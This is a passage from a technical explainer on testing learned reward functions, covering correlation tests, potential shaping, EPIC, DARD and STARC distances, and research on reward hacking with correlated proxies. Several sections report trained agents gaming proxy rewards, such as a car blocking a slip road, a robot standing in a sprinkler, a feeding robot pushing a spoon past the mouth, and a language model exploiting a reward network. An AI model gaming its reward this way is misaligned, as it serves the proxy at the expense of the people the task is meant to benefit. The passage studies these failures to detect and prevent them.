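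Agents trained on the D-REX rewards beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks. The exception was Pong, where the agent scored −9.5 and the best demonstration scored 14. A player who does well often survives longer, so a reward given only for staying alive might also have predicted returns well. To test this, Brown and colleagues trained other agents on a reward of 1 per step. The D-REX agents did better than these agents in every game except Pong.

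### Recent practice

Newer studies report correlation coefficients, and often compare the rewards themselves instead of the returns. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), Metz, Geiszl and colleagues simulate six kinds of human feedback, including ratings, comparisons, corrections and demonstrations. They learn a reward function from each kind and correlate it with the true one on held-out data from six simulated robots. Most kinds gave high correlations, but corrections and demonstrations gave lower ones. Metz and colleagues say this is because both come from an expert policy and not directly from the true reward.

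They then trained agents on the learned rewards and found only a weak relation between a reward's correlation and its agent's true score. The Ant agents fell short of the expert even though the correlations were high. Some Humanoid agents came close to the expert although the correlations were low, especially for rewards learned from demonstrations.

*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports Pearson's and Spearman's coefficients for nine IRL methods on six tasks: three mazes, a simulated kitchen, pushing a T-shaped block and turning a pen in a robot hand. Each data point is the true and the learned reward for one state and action. The paper's own method, LFIRL, averages 0.77 (Pearson) and 0.85 (Spearman). The next best averages are 0.69 and 0.76, from two different methods.

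The two coefficients can favour different methods. In the smallest maze, AIRL scores 0.65 on Pearson's and 0.86 on Spearman's, while ML-IRL scores 0.78 and 0.75. Chen and colleagues also train new agents on the LFIRL rewards. The Pearson coefficients for the smallest and largest mazes are almost the same, 0.83 and 0.84, but the agents reach the goal 98% of the time in the smallest maze and 31% in the largest. The largest maze is harder to learn, so its reward isn't necessarily worse, but a reader can't infer an agent's success from the coefficient.

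### When the test would be proof

A perfect correlation between true and predicted expected returns over enough policies establishes how the learned reward ranks policies outside the sample, because a policy's expected return is linear in its occupancy measure η. A high correlation over some trajectories is not enough to establish that ranking.

An occupancy measure has one entry for each state-action pair, so |S||A| entries for |S| states and |A| actions. The entries can't vary freely, because the traffic through each state has to balance:

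Σ_a η(s, a) = μ(s) + γ Σ_{s', a'} T(s | s', a') η(s', a')

where μ(s) is the probability of starting in s, and T gives the transition probabilities. There is one such equation for each state, which leaves |S||A| − |S| = |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions. Skalse and Abate prove that the occupancy measures never need more than this.

Call that number d, and choose d + 1 policies whose occupancy measures are affinely independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others with weights that add up to 1. (Three points that don't lie on one line are affinely independent, for example.) The occupancy measure of any other policy π is then a weighted sum of the chosen ones, Σ w_i η_i, with weights that add up to 1, though some may be negative. Now suppose that on the chosen policies the learned and true expected returns satisfy

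J_learned(π_i) = a · J_true(π_i) + b, with a > 0

Then for the policy π,

J_learned(π) = Σ w_i J_learned(π_i)

= a Σ w_i J_true(π_i) + b Σ w_i

= a · J_true(π) + b

The same line therefore fits every policy, and the learned reward ranks the policies exactly as the true reward does. This argument requires a Pearson coefficient of exactly 1. A Spearman coefficient of 1 is not enough, because it doesn't guarantee that the points lie on a line.

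In the corridor the agent acts in two cells and has two actions, so d = 2 and three policies are enough. Walking to the coffee, walking to the tea and pacing forever have affinely independent occupancy measures. Under the trivial reward, log π of the MCE expert, each policy's expected return is 9.15 lower than under the true reward. Because the difference is the same for all three, this proves that the trivial reward ranks every policy in the corridor correctly.

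For instance, an agent that steps right from cell 2 and tosses a coin in cell 3 has an occupancy measure equal to 0.84 times that of walking to the coffee plus 0.16 times that of pacing. Its true expected return is therefore 0.84 × 9 + 0.16 × 0 = 7.56, and its learned return has to be 9.15 less than its true return.

With 32 states and 4 actions, d is 32 × 3 = 96, so the proof uses 97 policies. A reward averaged over next states has 128 entries, and the 97 expected returns leave 31 degrees of freedom. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) identifies this freedom in general as |S| − 1 dimensions of potential shaping, with potentials that average zero over the starting states. The 97 policies therefore determine the reward except for this shaping, which never affects the ordering of policies.

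A reward that orders policies correctly also always passes this test. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also proves that the part of such a reward that affects the ordering points in the same direction as the corresponding part of the true reward, so the expected returns lie on a rising line.

Suitable policies are easy to find, because if the agent can reach every state, policies with randomly drawn action probabilities almost always have affinely independent occupancy measures. It is harder to get each policy's exact expected return under both rewards, from the same distribution of starting states. In a small gridworld, we can compute these returns by solving linear equations. For a simulated robot, we can only average over sampled trajectories, so the points will scatter around the line even if the reward is right. A robot's positions and speeds also vary continuously,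 so we have no finite number of states to put into the formula.

### False alarms

The ordinary test uses single trajectories, and there a reward with the right policy ordering can score badly.

One cause is trajectories that start in different places, because shaping then shifts some returns more than others, by −Φ(s_0).

The toll reward has a potential of −10 in cell 3. From cell 2, the true return is 9 for walking directly to the coffee and 4 for walking directly to the tea. From cell 3, the true returns are 10 and 3.6. The toll reward leaves the returns from cell 2 unchanged but raises those from cell 3 to 20 and 13.6. Over these four walks, the Pearson correlation between the returns under the two rewards is 0.53, even though the rewards are equivalent. If the potential were −1,000, the correlation would be 0.06.

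Gleave and colleagues found the same effect in a task where an agent accelerates left or right along a line to reach the middle. They compared a reward for being near the middle with a shaped version of it, over episodes with random starting positions. Their measure converts a correlation ρ into a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance between the two equivalent rewards was 0.56, which corresponds to a correlation of only 0.37. They point out that shaping can push the distance to any value when starting states are random. Comparing only trajectories that share a starting state avoids the problem.

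Trajectories that end in different states cause a similar error, through the leftover term γ^T Φ(s_T). With γ = 0.99, this term retains 61% of the last state's potential after 50 steps and almost none after 1,000.

Summing the rewards without discounting also distorts the comparison if the shaping assumes a discount. Without discounting, the true return of any walk to the coffee is 10. The toll reward gives 11 for the direct walk from cell 2, and 1 more for every detour back from cell 3, because entering that cell gives −9 and leaving it gives 10. The test should therefore use the same discount rate as the learned reward.

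Random transitions cause false alarms through S'-redistribution. Take the slippery floor and the alternative reward that pays 40 for slipping and nothing for reaching the coffee, which gives every policy its true expected return. Now let an agent start in cell 3 and keep stepping right:

| Slips before the coffee | True return | Return under the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 9 | 40 |
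| 2 | 8.1 | 76 |

The alternative return is always 400 minus 40 times the true one, so the correlation is exactly −1. This is the worst possible score, even though the alternative reward ranks every policy correctly. The score is a false alarm if the reward will only ever be used on this floor. It is a valid warning for someone who plans to use the reward on a less slippery floor, where it can send the agent to the wrong machine.

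### Steps, trajectories and policies

Researchers therefore compute correlations at three levels: the rewards of single steps, the returns of trajectories, and the expected returns of policies. Which of two learned rewards looks better can depend on the level. The next table gives Pearson coefficients with the true reward in the ordinary corridor. The steps are its four possible moves, the trajectories are the four walks at the start of this section, and the policies are walking to the coffee, walking to the tea, and pacing.

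| Learned reward | Steps | Trajectories | Policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toll reward (equivalent to the true one) | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tea at 9.5 (agent goes to the wrong machine) | 0.87 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Tea at −5 (right machine, wrong ordering) | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.68 |

When rewards are compared step by step, the one that sends the agent to the wrong machine scores higher than the one that is equivalent to the true reward. Shaping changes individual rewards even when it leaves behaviour unchanged, so a low step-by-step correlation is weak evidence against a learned reward. This may partly explain why Metz and colleagues found that agents trained on poorly correlated rewards could still perform well.

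Potential shaping also affects how to read the LFIRL results. LFIRL first recovers Q-values up to an unknown constant b(s) for each state, which the expert's action probabilities don't determine. It then sets b with a rule that favours small rewards. A different choice would add a term of the form b(s) − γb(s') to the reward, which is potential shaping. LFIRL's average score of 0.77 therefore depends partly on how well that rule matches the shaping the benchmark's designers happened to use, and a rival method could score lower with an equally good reward.

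A perfect correlation between the true and learned rewards on individual steps is strong evidence that the method has recovered the reward function. If the correlation holds across every possible transition, the learned reward equals the true reward multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. In a task that never ends, the constant doesn't change the ranking of policies, so the learned reward ranks them correctly whatever the transition probabilities are.

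Spearman's coefficient is less safe at this level, because ranking individual rewards correctly doesn't guarantee that their sums are ranked correctly. In the Atari experiments, Brown and colleagues passed the T-REX reward through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, before training agents on it. If one trajectory has rewards of 6 and 0 and another has 2 and 2, the first has the higher undiscounted return, 6 against 4. After the sigmoid, the returns are 1.50 and 1.76, so the second is higher, although the individual rewards are still in the same order.

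Comparing expected returns avoids all of these false alarms, provided that every policy starts from the same distribution of states. But the tester needs many trajectories from each policy to estimate one point on the plot. If the environment and the policies are deterministic and there is only one starting state, each policy produces a single trajectory, so plotting trajectories is the same as plotting policies.

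## How a wrong reward can pass the correlation test

A household robot receives a reward of 1 for each room it cleans and a penalty of 5 for each vase it breaks. An algorithm learns a reward function that also gives 1 per room but has no penalty for broken vases. To test it, a researcher collects five trajectories in which the robot cleans one, two, three, four and five rooms and breaks nothing. The true and learned undiscounted returns are equal on all five trajectories, so their correlation is 1.0.

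The researcher then trains a robot on the learned reward. The robot learns to clean eight rooms by rushing, and breaks three vases. Its return is 8 under the learned reward, the highest so far, but 8 − 15 = −7 under the true reward, the lowest. Adding this trajectory to the other five lowers Pearson's coefficient from 1.0 to −0.59 and Spearman's to 0.14.

The drop is large only because the test set is small. With 200 copies of each of the five harmless trajectories, adding the bad one leaves Pearson's coefficient at 0.95. An optimiser selects whichever trajectory scores highest, even if it is too rare in the test data to have much effect on the correlation.

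### What the test data can miss

Unless the tested policies vary in enough ways, a perfect correlation doesn't prove that a learned reward ranks all policies correctly. None of these five trajectories breaks a vase, so they all lie on one line when plotted by rooms cleaned and vases broken.

Including some broken vases in the test doesn't always expose the wrong reward. Suppose the clumsier robots also clean less, so that one robot cleans one room and breaks four vases, the next cleans two and breaks three, and so on up to five rooms and no broken vases. The true returns are −19, −13, −7, −1 and 5. They rise by 6 with each extra room because each extra room comes with one fewer broken vase, so their correlation with the learned returns is still 1.0.

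Data like these are easy to produce by accident. Researchers often generate test trajectories by adding random actions to an expert's behaviour, which tends to make every aspect of it worse at once. A test environment can also make features correlate. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always on the right, so agents can confuse running to the right with getting the coin. In that setting, a reward for running right would agree closely with a reward for getting the coin.

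Correlation also doesn't show whether the trajectory with the highest learned return is the best one. Suppose ten trajectories clean 1 to 10 rooms, and the robot breaks a vase in the one that cleans 10. The learned reward ignores the vase, so that trajectory has the highest learned return, although its true return is 5 and another trajectory's is 9. The correlation between learned and true returns is 0.85. The correlation is also 0.85 if no vase breaks but the robot that cleans one room also feeds the cat, which is worth 5 and which the learned reward leaves out. In that case, the trajectory with the highest learned return is the best. Some tests therefore also measure agreement within the top 10% of returns.

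### Accurate rewards and failing robots

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, looked for this failure in three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm reaches for a target. In the other two, a robot spoon-feeds a person or scratches an itch on a person's arm. For each task, they generated 324 trajectories by running an expert policy that took random actions between 0% and 100% of the time. They labelled each of the 52,326 possible pairs with the trajectory that had the higher true return, and fitted a neural network to the labels with the same formula as T-REX.

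Their test measured accuracy, the share of unseen pairs of trajectories that the learned reward puts in the right order. The test used every pair from 60 new trajectories, so accuracy can be converted to a rank correlation. An accuracy of 96.6% corresponds to a Kendall coefficient (the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order) of 0.93. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

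| Task | Test accuracy of the learned reward | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

To check whether the training had failed, Tien and colleagues scored both policies with the learned reward. In the feeding task, the policy trained on the learned reward scored 277 and the more successful policy scored 124. The worse policy also had the higher learned return in the other two tasks, so the fault was in the learned rewards. For HalfCheetah with the largest data set, however, the policy trained on the true reward scored 816 under the learned reward and the policy trained on the learned reward scored only 191, so the training had failed.

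The feeding robot's reward should fall as the spoon gets farther from the mouth. In most of the training trajectories, the spoon approached from the front, so the signed difference in position between the spoon and the mouth predicted the labels about as well as the distance did. The network learned the signed difference, and the trained robot pushed the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. In Reacher, states with high reward happened to have slightly faster joints. The trained arm folded up and spun much faster than anything in the training data.

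Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, helped a great deal in Reacher. It didn't help in the feeding task, because the misleading input there was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the true reward also depends on. Increasing the data from 780 pairs to 52,326 raised the success rate from 5.7% to 60.3% in feeding, but only from 0% to 1.3% in itch scratching.

Test accuracy was also a poor guide to which learned reward was better. With simulated label errors, rewards with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse policies than rewards with 98.5% that were learned from less data. Tien and colleagues also used EPIC, a distance that ignores scaling and shaping, to measure how far some of the learned rewards were from the true one. In the feeding task, a reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the true reward on the training data than one learned from clean labels (0.136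 against 0.165), but further from it on the states that agents reached while training on the learned rewards (0.164 against 0.130).

Some errors do show up in the training data. When Tien and colleagues hid the food from the reward network, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but usually spilled the food, succeeding 4% of the time. The learned reward had an EPIC distance of 0.68 even on the training data, about four times that of a reward learned with the food visible.

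McKinney, Duan and colleagues, in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, found related failures when they reused learned rewards to train new policies from scratch.

### Low error and high regret

Regret is the true return lost by following a policy chosen to do well under the learned reward. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that if the data cover every state and action, a small enough average error in the learned reward guarantees low regret. They also prove that for any fixed level of error, however small, some data distributions allow a learned reward to meet that level and still lead to high regret.

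The second result follows from a simple construction. For any bad policy, we can build a learned reward that gives the highest possible reward to every step the policy takes and matches the true reward on all other steps. The bad policy is then optimal under the learned reward. If its steps make up less than a fraction ε of the data, the average error is less than ε times the range of the rewards.

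Suppose that 0.1% of the recorded steps in the corridor enter the tea cell, and that the learned reward is correct except that it assigns tea 9.5 instead of 4. The average error per step is 0.001 × 5.5 = 0.0055. An agent trained on this reward walks to the tea and earns 4 instead of 9, so its regret is 5. The rarer the walks to the tea are in the recorded data, the lower the average error must be to rule out such a failure.

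Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems remain when training penalizes moving away from a reference policy, a common precaution in training language models.

### Means mistaken for ends

Covering every state isn't enough either, unless the correlation is perfect. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies one way a learned reward can be slightly wrong. For example, someone who eats vegetables for their health may dislike the taste. An observer who treats every choice as a sign of enjoyment will infer that this person likes vegetables, and so will assign a reward to eating them, when it was only a means to health.

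The example has three states: a waiting state with a reward of 0, a stepping stone with a reward of −1, and a goal with a large reward M. In the waiting state, an agent that tries to move reaches the stepping stone with a small probability ε. From the stepping stone, it can move to the goal or stay. The goal leads back to the waiting state. The agent maximises its average reward per step.

With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always tries to move spends about 1% of its time at the goal and averages a reward of 0.97 per step, which is the best possible. Suppose the learned reward is right except that it gives the stepping stone 5 instead of −1. The correlation between the true and learned rewards is 0.999 across the three states, or 0.998 when the states are weighted by how often the best policy visits them.

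Under the learned reward, always moving averages 1.03 per step, while staying on the stepping stone earns 5. An agent trained on the learned reward therefore stays there forever and earns a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result. Comparing policies would have exposed the problem, because the correlation between the true and learned averages is −0.76 across waiting forever, always moving and staying on the stepping stone.

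Marklund and colleagues prove this for a whole family of errors. Let V*(s) be the value of a state, meaning how much better than average an optimal agent does when it starts there. They consider learned rewards that, up to scale and an added constant, have the form

(1 − β) R(s) + β V*(s)

with β between 0 and 1. For any fixed β above zero, however small, the optimal policy under the learned reward is the worst one under the true reward, provided that M is large enough and ε small enough.

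An ordinary learning method can produce such a reward even with unlimited data. Suppose people choose between two steps by considering both the immediate reward and the value of the state each step leads to, but the algorithm assumes they consider only the reward. If the comparisons link all the states, the algorithm recovers the value function plus a constant instead of the reward. In the example with ε = 0.01, using this result as the reward produces the worst policy whenever M is greater than about 1.01.

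Unlike potential shaping, the learned reward in the example never subtracts the credit it gave earlier. The agent receives 5 at every step, so it can collect the same credit repeatedly.

The example requires an environment where the agent can't visit the high-reward state often but can linger in a state with high value and low reward. Marklund and colleagues find both conditions in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent on a learned reward in 2018. The agent had to cross a ladder to get a key, but it stayed on the top rung. The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues think their definition of mixing reward with value is probably too strict for real tasks.

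### A guarantee for policies that stay close

In all these failures, the trained agent spends its time where the test data were thin or missing. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) work out how much a correlation guarantees as a policy moves away from the data. They call any stand-in for the true reward, learned or hand-written, a proxy, and start from a base policy, such as typical human behaviour. A proxy is r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the states and actions the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less of the true reward than the base policy.

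For any new policy π that takes only steps the base policy sometimes takes, they prove that

(J_true(π) − J_true(base)) / σ_true ≥ (1/r) [ (J_proxy(π) − J_proxy(base)) / σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) χ²) ]

Here J is the average reward per step, with later steps discounted, and each σ is the standard deviation of a reward under the base policy. The χ² term measures how far the new policy has moved. With occupancy measures η scaled so that each adds up to 1, it is

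χ² = Σ η_π(s, a)² / η_base(s, a) − 1

The proof splits the proxy into a multiple of the true reward and a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward under the base policy. If both rewards are scaled to have a standard deviation of 1 under that policy, the remainder has variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the policy can raise the remainder's average by at most √((1 − r²) χ²). If the average proxy reward rises by more than this, the average true reward must rise too.

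The same argument works for average rewards without discounting, so we can apply the bound to the three-state example. Let the base policy be the one that always tries to move, so r is 0.998. The base policy spends 1/102 of its time on the stepping stone and the new policy spends all of its time there, so χ² is 102 − 1 = 101. The learned reward rises by 0.40 standard deviations and the penalty is 0.60. Under the bound, the true average could fall by as much as 1.972. It actually falls by 1.971, from 0.97 to −1.

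The penalty also shrinks slowly as the correlation improves. The factor √(1 − r²) is 0.44 when r is 0.9 and still 0.14 when r is 0.99. If the new policy does something the base policy never does, such as breaking a vase, the bound gives no guarantee.

A high correlation is easy to get on data like the training data. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if a learned reward's mean squared error under the base policy is at most ε times the variance of the true reward, its correlation with the true reward is at least 1 − ε. For example, a network fitted to the true rewards by regression that leaves 5% of their variance unexplained on data from the base policy will score at least 0.95. IRL algorithms never see the true rewards, so the same score is less assured for them and more informative.

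Laidlaw and colleagues tested the theory on five tasks:

- In a traffic simulator, the proxy is the average speed of all cars and the true reward depends on commuting time.
- In a pandemic simulator, the proxy leaves out the political cost of lockdowns.
- In a diabetes simulator, the proxy puts the cost of insulin ahead of the patient's health.
- For a language model, the proxy is a small reward network and a larger one stands in for the true reward.
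- In a gridworld, a robot waters tomatoes, and the proxy also pays it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes seem to be watered.

In every task the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, and training on the proxy alone made the true result much worse than the base policy's. In the traffic task, a car stopped for good on the slip road. That kept other cars from merging, so traffic on the motorway sped up while the cars behind it waited forever. Training with a penalty based on χ² avoided the collapse:

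| Task (true reward, higher is better) | Base policy | Trained on the proxy alone | Trained on the proxy with a χ² penalty | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not run |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

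Only the language model's proxy was learned from data, so the other four rows are indirect evidence about learned rewards. The table also makes the method look better than it is, because it uses the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, and nobody could choose it that way outside a benchmark.

What the penalty measures matters as well. Developers of language models usually penalise changes in the probabilities of actions. In a long task, a small change of this kind can lead to very different states, as when slightly less insulin at each step pushes a patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalties on action probabilities can't guarantee an improvement in general. (For a language model that gives a single response, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent.)

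Measuring the distance between occupancy measures usually requires a second neural network, which can also make errors. When Tien and colleagues added a penalty on this distance to their training, performance got even worse because the agent exploited the second network's errors.

### Preparing for the worst reward

The same correlation fits many possible true rewards. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider all of them, and train the policy that does best under the least favourable one. Once both rewards have been rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy, a new policy's worst-case true reward is

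r m − √(1 − r²) √(χ² − m²)

where m is its average proxy reward. Because this is the exact worst case, no guarantee based on the same information can be higher. In the three-state example it equals the actual result, since only two rescaled rewards there have the right correlation with the proxy, and the true reward is the worse of the two for this policy. Where the base policy never goes, the worst case has no lower limit.

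In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the new method's policies had better worst-case rewards than those from the earlier χ² method. The χ² method did worse partly because its second network had too little training, so its agents still entered states that the base policy never visited. Longer training reduced this. The worst-case averages exclude trajectories that entered such states, so they don't cover the most dangerous behaviour. Liu and colleagues reported separately how much time each policy spent in those states.

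The method also needs a value for r, which nobody knows without the true reward. Liu and colleagues tried several values for each task and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The values they kept ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for blood glucose. They say there is no principled way to choose r yet.

A second version assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. This assumption rules out many implausible rewards, and the worst-case weights show which features a policy is most likely to neglect. This version did less well when the true reward depended on a feature missing from the list, as the vases would be if the designer had thought only of rooms.

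### Errors that do no harm

A wrong reward can also score badly on a correlation test and still train a good agent. In the corridor, the reward that assigns −5 to tea does both. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves that some errors make training faster.

They study policy gradient, the usual way of training language models on a reward, in which each update raises the probability of outputs that score above the current average. In the simplest case, the score (or logit) that determines an output's probability grows at the rate

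probability of the output × (its reward − the current average reward)

Suppose a model can give an excellent answer worth 1, a mediocre one worth 0.8 or a bad one worth −1, and it initially gives them with probabilities of 1%, 50% and 49%. The average reward is −0.08. The mediocre answer's score grows at 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.44 and the excellent answer's at 0.01 × 1.08 = 0.011, about 40 times more slowly. The model soon gives the mediocre answer almost every time, and then improves very slowly because it hardly ever tries anything else.

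If the mediocre answer is mistakenly given a reward of −1 instead, the average falls to −0.98 and only the excellent answer is above it, so training moves straight towards it. Shang and colleagues prove that this mistake can shorten training by an arbitrarily long time if the excellent answer is rare enough at the start. The proof assumes a simple type of policy, exact updates and a single prompt. They also saw the effect in a language model that had to satisfy two constraints at once. When one constraint was much easier for the model at the start, giving half the reward for each constraint could leave it satisfying only the easy one, while rewarding only fully correct answers could teach it to satisfy both.

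Other errors make almost no difference. If an output's mistaken reward is below the current average, training will generally lower the output's probability, which does no harm unless the output was one of the best. Mistakes about outputs the model almost never produces also have little effect for a long time. The vase-breaking run might be that rare during short training, but a longer or more thorough search could still find it.

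These results concern the newly trained agent, so they matter most to someone who wants imitation. An observer who assigns tea a reward of −5 is still wrong about what the original agent likes, even if the new agent performs well.

Shang and colleagues also checked how well ranking accuracy predicts the result of training. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each, using another reward model as the true reward. They compared ordinary accuracy with a lenient version that doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if all the worse answers score below the language model's current average. The lenient version usually predicted the improvement in true reward better, but its rank correlation with that improvement stayed below 0.4, and some correlations in the experiments were negative.

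## Measuring the distance between two reward functions

The correlation tests above depend on which trajectories the tester collects. On a benchmark, the tester can also measure the difference between the two reward functions directly, as a single number, without training a policy.

The three best-known distances, EPIC, DARD and STARC, follow the same recipe:

1. Canonicalise: replace each reward by a standard representative of all the rewards that differ from it only by harmless changes, such as potential shaping.
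2. Normalise: divide the result by its own size, so that scale doesn't count.
3. Measure how far apart the two results are.

All three are pseudometrics. They are symmetric, they obey the triangle inequality (going from A to C through B is never shorter than going directly), and they can be zero for two functions that assign different rewards.

### EPIC and DARD

EPIC stands for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. The tester chooses a distribution over states and one over actions. Let M(x) be the average reward for leaving state x when the tester draws the action and the next state from these distributions independently, and let M̄ be the average of M over the states. The canonical form of a reward R is

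C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γM(s') − M(s) − γM̄

To see why this removes shaping, write Φ̄ for the average potential. Shaping adds these amounts to the four terms:

[γΦ(s') − Φ(s)] + γ[γΦ̄ − Φ(s')] − [γΦ̄ − Φ(s)] − γ[γΦ̄ − Φ̄] = 0

EPIC then takes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over a set of transitions and converts it to a distance with the formula already used for returns, √((1 − ρ)/2). Because Pearson's coefficient doesn't depend on the rewards' scale, this step both normalises the rewards and measures the distance between them. The distance runs from 0 to 1. A correlation of 0.9 gives 0.22, 0.99 gives 0.07, and no correlation gives 0.71, so an EPIC distance of 0.2 means the canonical rewards agree quite closely.

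In the corridor, the true reward gives 4, 0, 0 and 10 for entering cells 1 to 4. Suppose it gives the same amounts for impossible moves, such as a leap from cell 1 to cell 4, and that all moves count equally. The average reward for leaving any cell is then 3.5, and the canonical reward is the reward minus 3.5, so the correlations are the same as in the earlier step-by-step comparison. These correlations give a distance of 0.39 for the learned reward that assigns tea −5 and 0.25 for the one that assigns it 9.5.

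Again, the reward that sends the agent to the wrong machine gets the better score. This is more reasonable than it looks, because EPIC is designed to remain meaningful when the environment changes and so doesn't use the transition function. With a wall in front of the coffee, an agent that values tea at 9.5 correctly fetches the tea, and an agent that values it at −5 doesn't. Gleave and colleagues give a similar case, in which two gridworld rewards have the same optimal policy on a dry floor but different ones on a slippery floor. The EPIC distance between these rewards is 0.27, although training a policy on the dry floor would suggest that they are equivalent.

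The drawback is that EPIC needs reward values for moves that can't happen. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, point out that a 10 × 10 gridworld has at least 10,000 combinations of starting cell, action and destination, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can produce fewer than 400 of them. A hand-written reward usually gives sensible values for the impossible moves, but a neural network trained only on possible moves may give them almost any value. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, use the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. No training data resemble this, so the learned reward for it is likely to be arbitrary, and EPIC includes that reward in its result.

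Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), uses a model of the environment to choose the next states:

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γN(s') − N(s) − γE[ R(S', A, S'') ]

Here N(x) is the average reward for leaving x by moves the model allows. S' is a state the agent could reach from s, and S'' is one it could reach from s'. The rest of the calculation is the same as in EPIC. In simulations of bouncing balls and a robot arm, DARD predicted the performance of agents trained on learned rewards much better than EPIC did.

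DARD still includes some impossible moves. Its last term pairs a neighbour of s with a neighbour of s', and the agent may be unable to move directly from one to the other. For the step from cell 2 to cell 3, one such pair is cell 1 and cell 4. Wulfe and colleagues say these moves are much closer to realistic ones, and that the learned rewards they tested were not very sensitive to the error they cause.

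### STARC, worked by hand

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a whole family of distances, called Standardised Reward Comparison metrics. A member of the family can use any linear canonicalisation that removes both potential shaping and S'-redistribution and changes nothing else, any norm for the normalising step, and any distance that agrees with a norm up to constant factors. The canonicalisation they recommend for practical use is Value-Adjusted Levelling (VAL). It starts from any fixed policy π, good or bad, and computes V(s), the expected return from each state under π and the reward in question. Then

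C(R)(s, a, s') = E[ R(s, a, S') + γV(S') − V(s) ]

where S' follows the environment's transition probabilities. Averaging over S' removes S'-redistribution. On the slippery floor, the reward that pays 10 for arriving and the one that pays 40 for slipping both average 8, so they become the same function. The terms with V remove shaping, because shaping a reward by Φ lowers V by exactly Φ.

The result is the action's advantage, the amount by which its expected return exceeds the average return of following π from that state.

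For the corridor, let π toss a fair coin at each step. Under the true reward,

V(2) = ½ × 4 + ½ × 0.9 V(3)

V(3) = ½ × 10 + ½ × 0.9 V(2)

which gives V(2) = 5.33 and V(3) = 7.40. The canonical reward for stepping right is 0.9 × 7.40 − 5.33 = 1.33 in cell 2 and 10 − 7.40 = 2.60 in cell 3. The values for stepping left are the same with a minus sign, since the two actions have to average zero.

The toll reward has very different numbers (−9, 10 and 20 where the true reward has 0, 0 and 10), and V(3) rises to 17.40. But the canonical values come out as 1.33 and 2.60 again. Dividing each set of four values by its length gives:

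| Reward | Right in cell 2 | Right in cell 3 |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| Toll reward | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| Tea at −5 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Tea at 9.5 | −0.40 | 0.58 |

The minus sign in the last row means stepping right in cell 2 has become worse than choosing a direction at random. The final step is to take the L2 distance between rows, including the values for stepping left. The distance is √(2 × (0.155² + 0.107²)) = 0.27 for tea at −5 and 1.02 for tea at 9.5. These distances can range from 0 to 2, so halving them puts them on EPIC's scale.

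The next table compares the three distances. The last column gives the true return lost by an agent that is optimal for the learned reward, as a share of the gap between the best possible return (9) and the worst (0).

| Learned reward | EPIC | DARD | STARC | Return lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toll reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Tea at −5 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0% |
| Tea at 9.5 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 56% |
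| True reward × −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

Only STARC ranks the two wrong values for tea in the same order as the loss. DARD also uses the corridor's transitions, but here it compares each step's reward only with that of the other step available in the same cell. It doesn't add up later rewards, so it doesn't account for coffee being two steps away from cell 2.

The distances remove different changes:

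| Distance | Scaling | Potential shaping | S'-redistribution | Uses the environment's transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | Removed | Removed | Kept | No |
| DARD | Removed | Removed | Kept | Yes |
| STARC | Removed | Removed | Removed | Yes |

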